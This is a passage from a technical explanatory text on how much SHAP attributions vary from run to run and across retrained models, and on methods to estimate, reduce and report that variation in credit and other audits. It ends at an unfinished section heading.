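$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl[v(S_m \cup \{i\}) - v(S_m)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{M}}$$

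Here $S_m$ is the set of features ahead of $i$ in order $m$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the change from one order to the next. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, note that this estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average over many runs. The standard error, SE, measures how far a single run typically lands from the exact value. It falls with the square root of $M$, so halving it takes four times as many orders, and one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many. *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the standard 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The software can estimate $\sigma_i$ from the same sample, so the interval takes almost no extra computation.

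### Ten random orders for the loan applicant

The refused applicant in the loan example has an exact score of 25 for debt and 35 for the missed payment. Debt adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so each order is 15 points off the exact score, and $\sigma$ is 15. With ten random orders the standard error is about 4.7 points.

Let $k$ be the number of orders, out of ten, that start with debt. The estimate is then $40 - 3k$ for debt and $20 + 3k$ for the missed payment. If $k$ is 3, the estimates are 31 and 29, so debt wrongly appears to be the leading factor, as it does for any smaller $k$. Since each order has a 50% chance of starting with debt, $k$ is 3 or less with probability 176/1,024, so 17% of runs rank the two features wrongly. Two independent audits produce different leading factors when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2 × 0.172 ×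 0.828, or 28%. The two estimates add up to 60 in every run, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

With 100 sampled orders, the standard error drops to 1.5 points, and fewer than one run in 2,000 gets the ranking wrong. Two features have only two orders, so the software could compute both instead of sampling. Twenty features have more than two billion billion orders, so the software has to sample. The example shows how sampling error can change a ranking, but it doesn't indicate how often real audits disagree.

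Kernel SHAP instead fits the weighted regression described earlier to a random sample of coalitions, drawing each coalition with a probability proportional to its weight. Every model run then contributes to the scores of all the features, which makes the method more efficient. Its error is harder to analyse because the random sample enters the regression in two places, so Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured it by explaining one prediction from a census income dataset 250 times. Almost all of the error was random scatter, with virtually no bias, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so the square-root rule holds here too. They also derived a provably unbiased version of Kernel SHAP, but it needed at least 23 times as many samples for the same accuracy on each of four datasets. On the two loan features, Kernel SHAP's regression gives exactly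 the same estimates as permutation sampling, so ten sampled coalitions also produce a wrong ranking 17% of the time.

### Coalitions and background records

Chance enters through the draw of background records as well as the draw of coalitions or orders. *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI* (Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos) separates the two sources. Most software draws the background records at random from a larger dataset. The background is part of what defines a Shapley value, so each new draw slightly changes the quantity being estimated. But someone who receives two lists with different leading factors has the same problem whichever draw caused the difference.

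The loan example shows why using more feature orders does not reduce the error from sampling the background. Suppose the auditor computes both orders exactly but draws 100 background records from a large pool in which the four kinds of applicant are equally common. As before, the exact scores against the whole pool are 16.25 for debt and 21.25 for the missed payment. A record with only debt contributes 0 to the debt score and 50 to the missed-payment score, while a record with only a missed payment contributes 40 and 0. Extra records of either kind in the sample therefore raise one score and lower the other. The missed payment leads by 5 points on average, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so debt ranks first in about 6% of samples.

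Sampling coalitions and sampling background records each add error to an attribution. More coalitions reduce the first error and more background records reduce the second, but the number of model runs is the product of the two sample sizes. An auditor whose repeated attributions disagree needs to know which error is larger before increasing either sample.

### The explanation multiplicity study

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on realistic data. They used four tabular datasets: German Credit, a diabetes dataset, income records from the American Community Survey, and Give Me Some Credit (GMSC), a set of 45,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on payments. For each dataset they trained five kinds of model, from a single decision tree to FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables.

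The researchers then explained the model's prediction for every person in a held-out test set five times. Each run used 100 background records, the size common in the SHAP software's tutorials, and at most 1,024 coalitions. One random seed controlled the model's training and another controlled the background draw, so they could vary one while holding the other fixed. Five runs give ten pairs per person, and they counted how often the two runs in a pair disagreed.

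The next table shows the results for FT-Transformer when the model was fixed and only the explanation was rerun. Under random background draws, FT-Transformer had the highest top-three disagreement of the five models on every dataset.

| Dataset | Features | People explained | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature | People whose five runs did not all agree on the leading feature |
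|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| GMSC | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

In the GMSC row, two auditors who each ran the software once on the same borrower would name different leading factors in 43% of cases. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature was fairly stable, and most of the disagreement was over which feature ranked third. These results show that SHAP's leading feature can be highly unstable on a large, ordinary credit dataset at a common setting, but not that it generally is.

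GMSC has ten features and therefore exactly 1,024 coalitions. The budget covers all of them, so the disagreement should come almost entirely from the background draws. Hwang and colleagues are more cautious about this, since they could not control all the randomness inside the software. They think GMSC is so unstable probably because many of its features have small scores of similar size, so a slight change is enough to swap their ranks. They have only averages to support this, and did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features for individual borrowers.

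Two further experiments suggest the problem is not confined to one setup. The first, on the diabetes data, compared marginal scores with conditional ones estimated from the full training set. For FT-Transformer, the leading feature changed in 5.2% of pairs with the conditional rule and 7.1% with the marginal rule. For a simpler neural network, it changed in 5.8% and 9.0%. The second experiment used a heart arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, and the software kept only ten non-zero scores per patient. Two runs typically shared about five of the ten features, and the top three differed in 78% to 84% of pairs. With that many features, 1,024 coalitions and a background of 100 records are both tiny samples, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

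### Why a distance measure found almost nothing

Hwang and colleagues also compared runs by the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores, a common test of stability. By this measure, disagreement was close to 0% in every dataset and model, including GMSC.

Part of the reason is that distance and rank measure different things. If one run gives 0.031 and 0.029 to two features and another gives 0.029 and 0.031, the distance between the lists is under 0.003, yet the leading feature has changed. The other part is the threshold, because a pair counts as disagreeing only if its distance exceeds what a random model would produce by dividing a total score of 0.4 among the features. For ten features, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.125. On GMSC, where the average borrower has a risk of about 7%, two sensible explanations of the same prediction can hardly be that far apart. The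 near-zero figure is therefore weak evidence of stability, since almost any pair of runs would pass the test.

The rank figures have a simpler basis. For the top three features, the threshold is so low that a pair exceeds it whenever the two sets differ by even one feature, so the percentages count how often the list changed. Swapping two features whose scores differ by 0.001 hardly misinforms a validator who reads the scores, but it matters much more to an applicant who receives a short list of reasons without them.

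### Confident predictions and retrained models

Explanations can be unstable even for confident predictions. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions with a probability above 90% or below 10% with those between 40% and 60%. The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but confident predictions also produced rank changes as large as the random reference. On GMSC, explanations of confident predictions were less stable than those of uncertain ones for several models. This makes sense because few people in that dataset default. Most confident predictions there are of low risk, close to the average borrower's, so the scores divide up only a small difference and are all small.

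But attributions for refusals can also change between runs. In their German Credit example, FT-Transformer gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. The top three factors in one run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. In another they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. This applicant is an extreme case. The median applicant in the same test set had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

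The study also kept the explanation settings fixed and retrained the model with different seeds. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background sample did, with exceptions for some models. On the two large ones, redrawing the background sample changed them more. A plausible reason is that a model trained on only a few hundred records varies more from one training run to the next, but the study compares only four datasets, which also differ in other ways. When explanations change between runs, a lender with tens of thousands of past loans should probably check the explanation software first, while a hospital with 300 patients should probably start with the model.

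The study is also limited to one held-out part of each dataset, and its ten pairs per person are not independent because they come from only five runs. It used Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling for all five kinds of model to treat them alike, although lenders with tree-based models usually have a better method available.

### Exact algorithms for trees

A decision tree of depth four checks at most four features on the way to any end point, so whether a record reaches that end point depends on at most 16 combinations of known and absent features, however many features the model has. When a model adds up the outputs of many trees, its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values, so software can handle each tree separately. For 100 trees with 16 end points each, checking every combination requires at most 25,600 cases per background record, compared with more than a million coalitions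 for 20 features, and TreeSHAP needs even less computation.

TreeSHAP removes the need to sample coalitions. Musco and Witter (2024) use its output as the correct answer when they test other estimators in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. The conditional version of TreeSHAP uses the trees' own record counts, so it doesn't need a background sample either. The marginal version is exact only for the background it receives, so two auditors who each draw their own 100 records can still get different attributions. Passing the same file of records to the software each time prevents this.

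Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) note that the exact algorithms apply only to trees in which each split tests a single feature. The algorithms do not cover neural networks, or pipelines in which a tree model feeds into another calculation.

### Drawing coalitions more cleverly

For other models, several techniques get more accuracy from the same number of model runs. The simplest is paired sampling. Whenever the software draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, which contains all the features the first one left out. In the loan example, the complement of debt alone is the missed payment alone, and this pair gives the exact scores of 25 and 35. More generally, if two features have a joint effect, a random order assigns all of it to whichever comes second, and the reversed order assigns it all to the other. Averaging the two orders splits the effect equally, so the only remaining error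 comes from joint effects of three or more features.

Covert and Lee found that ordinary Kernel SHAP needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many samples as the paired version on four datasets, or about nine times on average. Current installations of the SHAP library already use paired sampling, and the disagreement in the multiplicity study remains even with it.

Control variates correct an estimate with the help of a simpler model. Goldwasser and Hooker replace the audited model with a quadratic approximation around the applicant's record, for which a formula gives the exact marginal scores. They also estimate the approximation's scores by sampling, with the same coalitions as for the real model. If the sample happens to overstate debt in the approximation by 3 points, it has probably overstated debt in the real model too, and they subtract a corresponding amount:

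$$\tilde\phi_i = \hat\phi_i^{\text{model}} - c\,\bigl(\hat\phi_i^{\text{approx}} - \phi_i^{\text{approx}}\bigr)$$

With the best choice of $c$, the variance is multiplied by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. Reported reductions reach 90% in some cases, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. The loan model is quadratic, so the correction would remove its sampling error entirely. The correction would help little if a model were far from quadratic around the record. Tree models have no usable derivatives, so the method has to build the approximation by changing features in large steps and rerunning the model.

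Kernel SHAP's sampling favours coalitions that are very small or nearly complete, a choice that Musco and Witter call heuristic. They calculated each coalition's leverage, meaning how much it matters to the regression, and found that it depends only on the coalition's size. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. They prove that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $d \log d$ is enough to make the regression fit nearly as well as it would with all $2^d$ coalitions. The accuracy of the scores themselves depends on how close the model's outputs for coalitions are to a sum of separate feature effects, so strong joint effects still require more samples. They also note that no efficient method can be expected to guarantee a small percentage error in the scores, because that problem is NP-hard.

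The next table gives the average error for an XGBoost model on four of their eight datasets, with ten evaluations per feature. The error is the sum of squared differences from the exact scores, divided by the sum of the squared exact scores.

| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (house prices) | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
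| Adult Income | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities (local crime) | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Across all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the error of the library's version. An error of 0.0139 still means that the estimated list is typically about 12% of its own length away from the exact one. Even a small distance does not guarantee the same ranking, as the GMSC results show.

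Newer estimators mostly continue in this direction. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) updates the scores batch by batch and reports up to 85% less computing time for comparable results. All of these techniques estimate the scores for a given value function. If the lender draws a new background sample for each run, the value function changes, so the scores can differ between runs even when each estimate has converged.

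### Larger and compressed backgrounds

A larger background reduces this disagreement but does not remove it. On GMSC with FT-Transformer, Hwang and colleagues found that the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 background records to 19% with 1,600, which takes 16 times as many model runs. Computing attributions once for the 9,000 test borrowers with 100 records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so 1,600 records would take more than two weeks if the time grows in proportion. In their tests, agreement also did not improve at every intermediate step.

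With small datasets, an auditor can use every training record as the background. On the diabetes data, this reduced disagreement to practically zero, because eight features have only 256 coalitions and the software can evaluate all of them, which leaves no randomness. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still had a different top three with the neural networks, even with all 790 training records as the background. With that dataset's 16 features, the software samples 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions, and this sampling is the only remaining source of randomness that could explain the disagreement.

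Another approach is to choose 100 records that represent the whole dataset well. Hwang and colleagues tested one such method, compress then explain (CTE). On GMSC, it reduced the share of pairs with a different leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%, but on German Credit and Diabetes it was no better than a random draw.

Many users take a shortcut called K-means, which groups the training records into 100 clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a background record, weighted by the size of the cluster. K-means greatly reduced the variation in explanations between runs because the clusters come out nearly the same each time. An auditor who tested only repeatability would therefore choose it.

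Hwang and colleagues then compared each method's explanations with those computed from the full training set using the same number of coalitions. For the decision tree on GMSC, the top three from K-means differed from the full-data top three in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% for a random draw of 100 records and 16% for CTE. Repeating the K-means calculation would produce the same discrepancies.

Scores computed from k-means centres are accurate, but for a different background and so a different value function. A cluster centre mixes values from different people, so it need not match any actual borrower, and the model's output for an average person is not the average of its outputs for real people. Someone who reads "SHAP values relative to the training data" will still take them for the full-data scores. The decision tree is the clearest case in the study, because for some neural networks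 the sampled and full-data runs did not reproduce exactly the same model output, so the background may not explain the whole gap there.

### Intervals and tests for the top ranks

An auditor can report the size of the sampling error instead of trying to remove it. Covert and Lee compute 95% intervals for Kernel SHAP scores and stop sampling once the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This rule suits readers who care about the general pattern, but it does not guarantee a ranking. If the scores run from 0 to 100, sampling may stop with a standard error of nearly 1 point, and two features at 50 and 50.5 can still swap places if the attribution is computed again.

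Even the intervals need care. Covert and Lee suggest estimating the variance of Kernel SHAP by splitting the sample into groups and comparing the groups' scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) found that this occasionally gave wildly wrong variances, so they used two other methods, which agreed with each other.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top-ranked feature would still rank first with unlimited sampling. If the test confirms it, they test the second feature against everything below it, and so on until a rank fails. A variant tests only whether the top $K$ features are the same set that unlimited sampling would give, in any order. They checked both tests on neural networks trained on five datasets, using 30 records from each dataset and 50 repetitions per record. The share of false confirmations never exceeded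 the chosen limit.

The tests often confirm very little. On German Credit, with a 5% error limit, they could not verify even the single leading feature for more than a quarter of the applicants. The reason is visible in the formula for the number of samples that separating two features takes:

$$n' = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 \bigl(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2\bigr)$$

For a 5% limit, $z$ is 1.96. In the loan example, the gap is 10 points and both standard deviations are 15, so each feature needs about 18 random orders of its own. If the gap were 1 point, each would need about 1,730. If two features have exactly equal scores, no number of orders is enough, and the correct report is a tie.

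The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. When both scores are computed from the same orders, as in the ten-order example, one is too high exactly when the other is too low, and the required number doubles to 35. This effect is much weaker with many features. Goldwasser and Hooker found that their tests stayed valid for Kernel SHAP, where the features share samples.

If an auditor keeps sampling until a test succeeds, repeated testing will eventually confirm something by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two procedures that allow for this. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid whenever sampling stops. At a 10% error limit, it verified the set of top five features on all five datasets, but on none of them could it verify their order for every record within its budget. When StableSHAP fails to separate two features, it discards their samples and draws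 larger ones for just those two. It verified the order of the top five on every dataset, and concentrated its computing on high-ranked features whose order was still unclear.

When an auditor can't reliably rank every feature, it is sensible to report tiers instead. For example, features 1 and 2 may both rank reliably above feature 3 even if their own order is uncertain. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes such tiers for a related kind of uncertainty, in which a tree model's scores could shift within limits that the user sets. A confirmed set of three features is often enough for a lender who needs to know the main factors behind a refusal.

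Neither intervals nor tests account for variation that the sampling left out. If the software uses one fixed file of 100 background records, a verified ranking is correct for those records, but another 100 could produce a different, equally well verified ranking.

### What a repeated audit has to fix and record

If a second auditor is to repeat the first one's calculation and understand any difference, both need the following:

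- The exact model file, including the steps that prepare the data, and the model's output for each person explained. In any run, the starting value plus the scores should equal this output. If the sums differ between two runs, the runs did not explain the same model, and comparing their scores is pointless.
- The kind of output the scores divide. For a credit model this may be a probability or its log-odds, and a feature can rank differently on the two scales.
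- The value function and the background records themselves. "100 random records" is not enough, and neither is "K-means with 100 clusters".
- The estimator and its software version, the number of coalitions, and any setting that forces small scores to zero, as in the arrhythmia experiment.
- The random seeds, chosen before anyone sees the results. Seeds alone are not sufficient, because Hwang and colleagues found that the seed for Kernel SHAP's coalitions had no effect when the software sampled them. It is safer to save the scores from every run.
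- The number of runs and how far they differed.

A fixed seed makes a calculation reproducible but no more accurate. With ten orders in the loan example, a lender who always used a seed that put debt first would get 31 and 29 every time. The second auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with the recorded settings, to check that the first auditor reported it correctly, and also with new seeds and new background records, to see whether the conclusion holds.

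Hwang and colleagues use the German Credit applicant with a 94% predicted risk to illustrate how to report several runs. The scores are in units of probability, and the ranks are out of 16 features.

| Feature | Median score | Lowest and highest score | Best and worst rank | Runs in which it made the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
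| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

They count a feature as stable if it makes the top three in at least four of five runs, an illustrative threshold, not a tested standard, and no feature here meets it. Five runs are too few to estimate these ranges well, but they show that this applicant's three main factors from a single run would have been largely due to chance. Her file therefore needs either many more samples or a statement that no three factors stand out.

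## Attributions for similar inputs and for retrained models

An auditor who computes attributions exactly and reuses a saved background file gets identical scores each time. The scores can still change when an applicant's record changes slightly or the lender retrains the model. Sampling error cannot explain these changes, so the auditor has to find out whether they reflect a real difference in how the model behaves.

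For similar inputs, the property at issue is stability, the agreement between attributions for slightly different records. One common definition limits how far the scores may move for a given change in the record:

$$d\bigl(\phi(x),\, \phi(x+\delta)\bigr) \le C\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores, $\delta$ is the small change, $d$ measures the distance between two lists and $C$ is a constant. For marginal scores in a linear model, $C$ is the largest weight. In a tree model, the output jumps at each split, so no single value of $C$ works for every pair of people on opposite sides of a split.

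Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, credit Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with showing in 2018 that local explanations are generally unstable. The linear case is an exception.

### When a change in the scores is a defect

Suppose a lender's model gives 60 risk points to anyone with a missed payment, whatever their debt. Applicants without one get 40 points if they owe £10,000 or more, and 0 otherwise. Two applicants with no missed payments owe £9,990 and £10,010, so the model gives them 0 and 40 points, and the attribution for debt also jumps from 0 to 40. This jump is faithful to the model's sharp cutoff, and a method that smoothed it away would hide the cutoff from the auditor.

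If both applicants also have a missed payment, both score 60. Against a background applicant with no debt and no missed payment, the exact Shapley values are 0 for debt and 60 for the missed payment if the debt is £9,990, but 20 and 40 if it is £10,010. The extra £20 of debt does not change the output, and neither would removing the debt entirely. The Shapley values differ because they also depend on how the model scores people with no missed payment.

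Whether that is a defect depends on the auditor's chosen reference. The change in scores is misleading if she wants to know what would happen to these applicants without their debt, because the answer is the same for both. If she wants the Shapley division itself, both lists are correct.

### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, condensed stability into a single number. They apply many small random changes $T$, average the distance that the scores move, and convert this drift $\Delta$ to a scale from 0 to 1:

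$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[d\bigl(\phi(x),\, \phi(T(x))\bigr)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

The Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) has separate versions for noise in the input, a redundant feature, a later version of the model, a shift in the population and the step from one moment to the next in a time series. Sengupta and colleagues tested it on brain recordings (EEG), activity-sensor data, Norwegian electricity demand and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten random seeds and 500 random samples. The table gives the drift under noise and over time for three of their methods, where lower means more stable.

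| Method | EEG, noise | Activity, noise | Electricity, noise | EEG, time | Activity, time | Electricity, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.755 | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.875 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.949 |
| Random scores | 7.066 | 32.556 | 6.356 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

SHAP's index is between 0.51 and 0.57 under noise. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that popular methods fail widely, but I would not put much weight on the absolute values.

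The index depends on the units of the scores. A drift of 0.01 in probabilities becomes 1 in percentage points, which lowers the index from 0.99 to 0.50. The ranking of the methods is more robust, and barely changed when the researchers used other distance measures (rank correlations of at least 0.92). The results also contain an impossible value, a negative drift for SHAP between versions of the activity model. MCIR, the best-scoring method, has zero drift by construction.

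In the time columns, random scores were steadier than SHAP on all three datasets, so noise can score better than a real explanation on this measure.

### Stable but unfaithful

Sengupta and colleagues included the extreme case, a method that gives everyone the same scores. It had a perfect index of 1 over time, although its scores had no predictive use (an $R^2$ of about zero). Gradient times input had an index of only 0.21, but an $R^2$ of 0.87. Sengupta and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. "Necessary" is too strong for a model with sharp cutoffs, where a faithful attribution has to change abruptly.

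Ralinirina and colleagues trained models to classify malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features. They then added noise to each of 30 test records ten times to measure how stable the explanations were. The most stable combination of explanation method and model was SHAP on XGBoost, which scored 0.978 out of 1. For some records, however, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero because the model's prediction was nearly certain. Explanations that are all zeros match perfectly, so they can raise the stability score.

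The paper's removal test could not show whether the feature ranking was right. Fidelity was 0.620 whether the top three features or 82 of the 83 were replaced with their averages, and LIME's ranking gave almost the same figures. Fidelity is defined as one minus the relative change in the output, so a value near 1 means that removing the "important" features barely changed the output. The paper instead interprets a high value as evidence that those features matter. Fidelity makes up half of the combined Trust Score, so that half rises when the features ranked as important have less effect on the output.

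### Why equally accurate models give different rankings

Retraining raises a different problem, which the copied feature shows in its simplest form. Because $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data, every model of the form

$$f_w(x) = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2$$

gives the same output for every real person. For someone with both features at 1, the marginal scores are $0.5w$ and $0.5(1-w)$, and they are exact for every $w$. Nothing in the data favours one value of $w$ over another, so the choice falls to the training algorithm and its random numbers.

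Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, distinguish two forms of multiplicity. Under predictive multiplicity, equally accurate models make different predictions for some people. Under procedural multiplicity, equally accurate models work differently internally, even if their predictions match. They cite two credit models that make identical predictions on every record, although one is explained by gender and the other by income and tax payments. Greater accuracy does not necessarily remove the problem, because more flexible models are also more sensitive to random choices in training.

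An auditor can't reliably detect unstable explanations by checking that models' predictions agree. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, studied Shapley explanations on three risk-assessment datasets. Explanations for the same person were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory across models with very similar overall performance, and disagreement between predictions did not reliably indicate disagreement between explanations.

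### Reporting only what all good models share

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose to report a ranking only where every good model supports it. They take all the models in a class whose error is at most $\epsilon$, known as the Rashomon set, and place feature $j$ above feature $i$ only if

$$|\phi_i(h, x)| \le |\phi_j(h, x)| \quad \text{for every model } h \text{ in the set.}$$

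They leave two features unranked if their order differs among good models, and they drop a feature if the sign of its score differs among good models.

Their first example has four features, two of which, $x_1$ and $x_2$, play symmetrical roles. They trained five neural networks with similar errors. Four ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, while the second most accurate ranked $x_1$ higher. Averaging the networks gave $x_2$ a score of 4.65 and $x_1$ a score of 3.90, which suggests a difference that does not exist in the data-generating process. The shared ranking places both above $x_3$ but does not order them relative to each other. It omits $x_4$, which was pure noise.

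The second example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending. Laberge and colleagues compared a 22-year-old Black man who had a high risk score with a 54-year-old white man who had a low score and a longer criminal record. In their best-fitting model, race had a positive share of the difference. In some models with a loss within 2% of the best, race had a negative share, but age was the top factor in all of them. The result cannot show what COMPAS does, because these models were stand-ins fitted to COMPAS scores. They used seven features, while the real system uses 137 factors.

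Even with access to the real model, this method would suit some audits badly. If the deployed model used race but an equally good alternative did not, the shared ranking would omit race. That omission is correct for the whole set of models, but it would hide what a discrimination audit is meant to find. The result also depends on the tolerance $\epsilon$, since a looser tolerance admits more models and leaves fewer shared statements. The method has exact calculations for additive models and kernel regression and a conservative approximation for random forests, but it does not cover gradient boosting.

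### The Attribution Impossibility

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) presents a theorem that no feature ranking can have three properties at once when models order two features differently. The ranking would have to follow each model's scores, stay the same for all models and put every pair of features in order. (The paper calls the last property "complete", which has nothing to do with scores that sum to the output.) For example, if one model scores debt above income and another scores income above debt, no single order can follow both. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers and has not been peer reviewed.

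The result follows directly from multiplicity and would hold for any scoring method. Caraker and colleagues checked it by computer, but that check cannot show how often real models reverse a ranking. The theorem is useful mainly because it makes explicit a lender's choice between reporting one model's ranking and reporting a shared ranking with ties.

Their experiments suggest that the choice matters when two features are both correlated and about equally important. In 50 XGBoost models trained on breast cancer data, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in 2%. On 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable.

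A simulated credit test gave a much worse result. Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason differed between models. The researchers deliberately made the features nearly interchangeable, so this is what can happen when a lender records income in five columns, not a typical rate.

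Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the most important feature changes with the random seed in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. But their method counts a dataset as unstable if any one pair of correlated features swaps order in more than 10% of 20 models (at least three), even if both features rank near the bottom. The 68% is therefore not the share of datasets with an unstable top feature, which would have to be counted directly. Datasets with many features also have more chances to meet the criterion, which may explain much of the rise from 35% among those with fewer than 20 features to 93% among larger ones. With 30 independent pairs that each truly swap 5% of the time, a dataset would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable. The preprint also gives the survey's statistical power as 60% in one passage and 32% in another.

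### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the absolute SHAP values. This steadies a ranking when one feature really is more important on average. The number of models needed to keep swaps to about 5% is

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is now the average gap between two features' importance and $\sigma$ is how much that gap varies between models. If the gap is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough. If it is a tenth, the lender needs 271, and if it is zero, the features are tied and no number will separate them.

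In the study's own breast cancer data, the least stable pair of features still swapped in 30% of comparisons after averaging over 25 models, which contradicts the claim that 25 models bring swaps below 1%. The rate was 45% with either one model or ten. It fell to zero with 50, but the study trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 probably contained the same ones.

An average over models also describes the group rather than the deployed model. If half the models use $x_1$ and half use its copy $x_2$, the averaged marginal scores are 0.25 each, the same as under the conditional rule. A lender whose own model uses only $x_2$ would be explaining its decisions with scores that do not match that model.

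The lender can make the averaged scores faithful by deploying the average of the 25 models, though it then has to run all 25 for every applicant. SHAP is linear, so averaging the models' signed scores gives the same result as scoring a single model that averages their outputs, provided that the background is the same. Black and colleagues report that a related approach, a majority vote over similar models, makes both predictions and explanations steadier.

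### The deployed model or the procedure that produced it

The deployed model is the right one to audit when the claim is that a lender's model ignored a protected trait, or that it refused a particular person for particular reasons. Such an audit concerns one model file and the decisions it made. The existence of other good models does not make the deployed model's exact attribution scores wrong, and scores averaged over those models are the wrong evidence.

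An audit of the training procedure examines what kind of model the lender's data and training code tend to produce, so an attribution from one model is only a single sample. The auditor needs several retrained models and should report how often a feature ranked first, along with any ties. Giving each group of correlated features one score also helps, because the total for $x_1$ and its copy is the same in every model $f_w$.

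The difference matters at the next routine retraining. Suppose the March model refuses an applicant mainly because of her salary, and the April model refuses her mainly because of her bonus. Both attributions can be faithful. If the audit covered the March model, its findings don't apply to the April model, so the lender must recompute them and keep the March findings to defend decisions made with the March model. If the audit covered the training procedure and found that income mattered in some form, the April result is consistent with that finding. If income no longer mattered in a retrained model, that would be a reason to look for a change in the data or the code.

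Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because routine retraining usually brings in new records. Caraker and colleagues held the seed constant and trained 50 models on different 80% samples of the same data, and 45 pairs of features still swapped places in more than 10% of comparisons. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the background draw separately, and they likewise treat attribution differences between retrained models as possibly real differences in behaviour.

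Multiplicity also lets developers choose a model for its explanation. Black and colleagues warn that a developer could search among models with the same predictions for one whose inputs look harmless, while keeping a disparity between groups. Examining the deployed model alone would not reveal that search. They propose that developers write down in advance the requirements a model must meet besides accuracy, for example that it uses only recent banking activity and has nearly equal true positive rates across groups. Developers would also record how they chose among the models that qualified. An auditor can compare that record with the models the developer trained and rejected, some of which may be simple enough to read. An outside auditor has to ask the vendor for those models or limit her conclusions to the version she tested.

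## Attribution and causal explanation

With the deployed model and its exact scores in hand, an auditor knows how a method divides an applicant's points among the inputs. Most readers take such a list as causal. They see debt near the top and conclude that debt caused the refusal, or that paying it off would reverse the decision. These are different claims, and an audit has to keep three questions apart:

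- The input question: how would the model's output change if someone altered one number in the applicant's record and left the others alone?
- The action question: how would the output change if the applicant did something about her situation, with all the side effects of doing it?
- The origin question: what brought about the situation that the record describes?

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions that a refused loan applicant might ask. The input question is what profile would have got her the loan, and the action question is what she could have done to develop that profile. Running the model is enough to answer the first, but answering the second requires knowing how her circumstances affect one another. The origin question may involve facts that nobody recorded.

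### A job loss behind the refusal

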